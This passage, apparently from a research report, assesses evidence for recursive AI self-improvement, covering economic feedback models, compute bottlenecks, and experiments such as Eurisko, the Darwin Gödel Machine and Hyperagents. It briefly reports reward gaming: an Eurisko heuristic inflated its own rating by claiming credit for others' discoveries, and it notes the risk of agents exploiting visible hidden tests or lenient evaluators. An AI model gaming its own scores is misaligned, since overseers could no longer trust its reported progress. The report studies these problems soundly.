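For each of the two, Tadepalli calculates a return, the number of doublings that one doubling of total research effort produces. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1. He also calls these returns r, but he defines r differently from Ord. Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Tadepalli's r for efficiency is a ratio, λ/β in the simplest case. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Tadepalli's is 1.5. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but the numbers are otherwise not comparable.

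He estimates that each year AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient and the research staff of leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency grew 1.07 times as fast as staff. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon and attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then estimates how working hours divide between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do.

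| | Estimated return | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The simulations draw each input at random from a range that covers the published evidence. An explosion occurs in 49% of them, but Tadepalli says the data are too poor to treat this as the probability of an explosion. The typical return on capability in the simulations, 2.01, is also lower than his main estimate. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because the return on efficiency is lower than the return on capability in 80% of the simulations.

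The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this growth. Three are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year, and the fourth is only about 9%. Using the highest estimate alone would give a return of about 1.4, and the lowest alone about 0.1.

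The capability estimate looks safer, but the evidence for it is weak. The split of work between short and long tasks is based on 96 of METR's tasks, and the main estimate uses only the 15 that take people more than four hours. If Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and the return falls from 3.45 to about 1.4.

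The model also leaves out some important possibilities. It assumes that people always have some tasks that AI can't do, so it can't describe fully automated research. An AI system that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient, though Good had this kind of improvement in mind. Above all, computing power in the model is used only to run the AI researchers. Training new systems and testing ideas also take computing power, and the model doesn't limit either.

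### Computing power for experiments

If T's successors think faster but can't run more experiments, their progress depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. A researcher with more time might design a better experiment or use a small experiment to predict the result of a larger one. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and the only way to find out which ones fail may be to train a large model.

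Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily employees and computing power can replace each other. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power. If σ is 0, a company uses the two in the same proportions as before, because neither can replace the other. If σ is 2.58, it uses about 28% more computing power per employee.

If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible without more computing power when λ is greater than β, as in Ord's equation. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour achieves less and less, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive these conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They find the last requirement fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, research by people alone would be enough for an explosion.

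Two estimates of σ, both based on the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, conflict. Counting all research computing power alike gives a σ of 2.58, because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought much more of it per employee. Counting how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. The largest models had grown so fast that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper.

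The first answer allows an explosion and the second nearly rules it out, so the possibility of an explosion depends on whether AI research needs experiments at full scale. The data can't settle this, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training. Using the wrong fraction wouldn't affect the answers if the true fraction stayed the same every year, but if it changed, both answers could be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

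The first answer is also less stable than the second. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. The 0.89 result is on the other side of the dividing line, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The second answer stayed close to 0 or below it in every check.

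T could partly avoid the problem by learning more from small experiments. If it could predict the behaviour of a large model from one a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. A single improvement of this kind speeds up research once but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, T's successors would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

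Training may be a bottleneck as well. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most past progress in algorithms came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. Their figure for progress that doesn't depend on scale, 9% a year, is the lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates. If better algorithms help only when companies also train larger models, progress would slow once computing power stopped growing, however many AI researchers were at work. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. With fixed computing power, they might look for and find different methods.

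### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already speed up by itself if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. how much efficiency rises for each 1% of extra research effort, in percent;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
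3. how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises.

They take the first number to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index, the ECI, and estimate the third number at 6.5 from the past effect of computing power on ECI scores. The second number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point has to increase research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

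Nobody has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Scores rose by about 16 points over the same period, which began in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Even if it were accurate, faster researchers would speed up only part of the research, because experiments still take computing power.

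On these figures, present feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues believe it is getting stronger, because recent models help with research far more than early ones did. The 9% average could hide a large change. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation assumes that an ECI point means the same at the top of the range as at the bottom, which is doubtful.

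In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, such as shortages of data or computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

The calculation also leaves out some sources of feedback. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computers, but this takes longer than improving software. Improvements also spread between companies. In Burtsev's model, an industry can sustain an acceleration even when no company in it could do so alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two similar companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but across both companies, each improvement leads to 1.1 more. This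 is close to Hanson's view that improvement happens across a whole economy, and it suggests that measurements inside one company could miss an acceleration.

Feedback above the threshold might not last, either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the work than others, and the remaining parts will become bottlenecks. Some parts may also be close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

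A measurement taken during such a spurt would look just like one taken at the start of an explosion. Ord argues more generally that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity, because what happens at higher levels of capability could reverse the result. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times, which are much easier to measure than intelligence.

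## What existing self-improving systems have shown

Several programs have now rewritten themselves for dozens of rounds, which gives some direct evidence on whether later rounds gain more or less than earlier ones. A system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself, so a rising test score doesn't by itself show recursive self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion called "recursive gain". A system achieves this if it helps to build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gains more from the same resources. For example, if a system needs 100 experiments to raise its score by five points and its successor needs only 80 to gain another five, that is a recursive gain. If the successor needs 120, it is still better than the original system, but progress is slowing down. Recursive self-improvement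 requires such gains to continue along a series of systems.

The successor starts from a higher score, where improvements are usually harder to find, so it can progress more slowly even if it is more skilled. A fairer test gives the old designer and the new one the same program to improve and the same number of attempts. The two most informative experiments so far used roughly this test.

### Eurisko

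The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built the best-known early self-improving system, Eurisko, around 1980. His previous program, AM, explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". Eurisko could use its heuristics to revise one another and to create new ones. Lenat still chose its subjects and weeded out poor results. In 1981 he won a national war-game tournament with a fleet that Eurisko had helped to design by running simulated battles, and he won again the next year. He gave the program about 40% of the credit.

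The battles were an outside test, but Eurisko also rated its heuristics itself, and those ratings were easier to corrupt. One new heuristic reached nearly the top rating just by adding its name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries.

According to Hall, AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning that early AI researchers wanted, but both stalled after appearing to work well. After decades of similar results, many researchers dismissed the idea of unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall saw the same limit in genetic programming, where the search for better programs becomes unmanageable as the programs grow more complex. But he argued that evolution faces this problem too and should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, there must be some way to keep narrowing the search as complexity grows. Hall's argument suggests that the limit is avoidable,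 but it doesn't include a method for writing a program that avoids it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A modern language model narrows the search by proposing changes that already make some sense. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used one in a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffolding, the code around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a way of working. The models themselves, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never change. Each round has four steps:

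1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

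The chance of picking an agent as the parent is proportional to:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is its number of working children. With no working children, an agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05. The rule therefore favours good agents but still gives those with few children a chance to be selected.

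People wrote this rule, the instructions for o1 and the tests, and the system can't change any of them. The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, which contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. The new agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

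Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system, in which improved agents also made changes. About 60% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on self-improvement. The other 40% came from letting improved agents design their successors, which is evidence of recursive gain. The improved agents also made fewer broken successors. About 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared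 with 33% when the starting agent made every change.

Ten points on 50 Polyglot tasks is only five tasks. But three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score of 38% probably wasn't due to chance.

Removing the archive hurt performance even more, because one bad change then held back every later agent. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored worse than their parents, one of them from round 56. The full system was therefore still finding improvements in the last 24 rounds, while the gains of the version with a fixed designer soon tapered off. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

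The scores probably exaggerate the improvement. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% rather than 38%, while the starting agent's score barely changed, at 14.2%. This reduced the gain from 24 points to 16.5. Picking the best of many candidates on a small set of tasks tends to exaggerate gains in this way, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had no safeguard like the two-gate rule.

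In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. These problems make a score of 50% hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing versions, since all were tested on the same benchmark.

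Another concern is that o1 could see the hidden tests for tasks an agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and found no sign that agents had built in the answers. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it, so it had learned something more general than the answers to particular tests.

It's less clear whether the improvements work with other models. The scaffolding developed on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19% to 59.5%. But the scaffolding developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 32.0% to 33.3%. Zhang and colleagues count both Polyglot results as successful transfers, but each gain is only about three tasks out of 225. Much of that scaffolding probably made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

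### Changing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at rewriting itself. This is plausible because rewriting itself is a coding task, but an agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that can modify both parts. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed. In the main experiments, so does the rule for choosing which existing agents to modify next.

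Hyperagents spent 100 rounds improving at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and at writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. Their median test score rose from 0 to 0.71 on the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot. When the researchers kept the original meta agent throughout, the system reached only 0 on the papers and 0.21 on the robot.

The researchers then moved the evolved hyperagents to a job they had never practised, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. To measure skill at improvement alone, they froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve a task agent. They also tried transferring only one of the two parts:

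| Task agent | Meta agent | Median gain in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.10 | 0 to 0.56 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. This is strong evidence that a program can become better at making better programs, even for a new kind of work. The meta agents had added useful general tools, such as a record of past scores and a memory for plans. According to one stored note, a change had gone too far, causing the paper reviewer to accept 94% of papers and its accuracy to fall from 61% to 52%. The next round corrected the instructions.

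The size of the gain is misleading, though. The original task agent scored zero at grading because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because the language model knew nothing about mathematics. A meta agent that had learned to fix the format would score much higher for that reason alone, so part of the 0.62 comes from a repair that can be made only once.

The evidence for compounding is much weaker. In a longer test of 200 rounds, with the meta agents free to change again, the evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and the original ones 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The evolved hyperagents improved faster early on, but the original ones nearly caught up. The evolved ones had already reached 0.63 in 50 rounds with their meta agents frozen, only 0.01 less than in the longer test. Zhang and colleagues note that gains get harder at higher scores, and acknowledge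 that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### Better searches and lower returns

Other successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine search more efficiently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score may still be worth modifying if its descendants do well.

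*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) instead gives the agent more evidence about what went wrong. The agent can compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at a task with one by an agent from another lineage. Suppose it fails a task that depends on ten features of the scaffolding, one of which is faulty. A random guess at the faulty feature is right a tenth of the time. If the agent fails a second task for the same reason, and that task shares only three of the ten features, a random guess among those three is right a third of the time. The comparison helps only if both failures have the same cause.

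With the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model unchanged, this method raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffolding scored 96.9% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results show that a fixed model can have a great deal of ability that goes unused with poor scaffolding. Later rounds could raise the Qwen agent's score on this test by at most 6.7 points.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) measured the gains one round at a time. Its system alternates between improving a model's data and improving its harness (scaffolding), and each model proposes and judges its own changes. The table shows the average for six models. The last column divides each gain by the points still missing from a perfect 100.

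| Round | Score before | Gain | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 7.3 | 37% |
| 2 | 87.3 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 3 | 90.1 | 1.2 | 12% |

The gains shrank faster than the remaining room for improvement, so the limit of 100 doesn't fully explain the slowdown. If each gain continued to be about 40% of the one before, the average would level off at about 92.

Letting the system also revise its policy for making improvements helped only somewhat. It kept 68% of its policy edits in the following round, compared with 38% when it could not revise that policy. It reached a plateau in round 5 instead of round 4. The paper defines a plateau as a round that gains no more than 1.5 points.

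*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that gains must shrink whenever quality has a fixed ceiling, as it does on any bounded score. It also claims that an unchanged model can impose such a ceiling on its scaffolding.

The ceiling may still rise. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a script to run tests in isolation, then reuses it in later rounds. The agent can then check fixes it couldn't check before, although the model is the same. But improvement could still plateau as the agent collects more such tools, because each new tool may add less than the last.

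Harder tests can also allow more improvement. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators change along with the agents, but only between stages of the search. The resulting coding agents outperformed a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine on two benchmarks. The method also allowed improvement at writing papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. However, scores from different stages aren't directly comparable. If the evaluator becomes more lenient, an agent's score can rise while its work stays the same, so an independent test is still needed to tell whether the agents have improved.

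### Models that set their own tasks

Unlike better scaffolding, training can raise a model's own ability. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model trains on problems it makes up. It writes a short Python program and an input, and a code executor runs the program to find the output. The model must then predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Training rewards the model for correct solutions and for setting problems it can solve only some of the time.

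The model's weights and the problems it works on change, while the learning algorithm, the types of problem and the executor stay fixed. The executor verifies the model's answers, and its output doesn't depend on what the model predicted, so it provides an independent test, much as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero.

Absolute Zero used no human-written problems for this stage of training, whereas a comparable project, PRIME-Zero, used 457,000 maths problems and 27,000 coding problems. The "zero data" description applies only to this stage, because the starting models, 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

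Chen and colleagues describe similar systems in which one model sets problems for another. In R-Zero, a Challenger tries to find problems at the limit of a Solver's ability, and the two improve together. Agent0 applies the same idea to tasks that require tools. Chen and colleagues conclude that such methods work very well when a program can check the answers. They also cite a study that found training tends to collapse when it lacks either a filter on its data or a reward tied to something real.

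Without an outside check, a model can train on its own mistakes. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to 17 × 24 being 418. If training rewards confidence, that probability will rise further, whereas an outside check such as a calculator would give the correct answer, 408. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that found this problem in self-rewarding models, which gave confident mistakes too much reward.

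In one study, models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information in each version fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round restored progress. This showed that the models could still improve, which makes it less likely that the changes shrank simply because the answers no longer needed much revision.

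Some methods work without an outside check. Chen and colleagues describe one in which a model filtered its own solutions to questions with no answer key and improved at maths, science and coding. A model may improve this way by making better use of what it already knows. If it gets a question right in six attempts out of ten, training on its most common answer could make it right almost every time. But if it is right in two attempts and gives the same wrong answer in five, the same training makes it worse. Either way, once the model always gives the same answer, it can learn nothing more from this method.

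Even a sound verifier doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lin on coding models whose success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes nearly to zero, even though the reward depended on real test results. A system that sets its own problems may also settle on a narrow range of problems that earn rewards, leaving the solver little new to learn.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that improvement was strongest where the verifiers were strongest. Proof checkers did best, followed by tests that run code, models that act as judges, and finally a model's confidence in itself. The researchers call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, and add that nobody has established how much outside checking is needed to prevent collapse.

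### AI that helps to build AI

None of these experiments produced a new frontier model, but the companies that build such models increasingly use AI in the work. According to Chen and colleagues, the clearest example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose programs and automatic tests to select the best. People chose the problems and supplied the tests, and AlphaEvolve found faster code for multiplying matrices, better schedules for Google's data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips, all of which help Google develop AI.

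In Anthropic's self-reported results, the speed-up its models achieve on a piece of training code has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times. This shows rapid progress at one useful task, but the effect on research depends on how much time that code takes. If it took half of a training run, a threefold speed-up would make the whole run 1.5 times as fast, and a 52-fold speed-up would make it just under twice as fast.

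Anthropic also reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. If Claude did this 26% instantly but sped up nothing else, and the tasks had to be done one after another, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before.

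Despite the growth in that share, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. This assessment also comes from the company, but it fits the calculation by Cunningham and co-authors that present feedback is too weak to sustain itself. There could still be a smaller effect, but it would be hard to separate from the effects of staff and computing power, which have also grown from one model to the next.

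In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam concluded from OpenAI's data that performance on the company's real research tasks was flat. But OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate on its two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. The results may differ because they cover different tasks or periods, and neither shows whether an AI system that does more research also produces successors that improve faster.

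*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested research ability more directly. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have appeared since. But the study shows that an agent can carry out a whole project without producing research that experts accept.

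Judging which projects are worth doing is difficult for models too. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. Compared with reviewers' scores, the models' assessments were consistently too optimistic. In a separate test, instructions written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while instructions written by language models made no measurable difference. To improve its successors without human help, T would need to choose promising experiments and write instructions that pass on what it learned from them.
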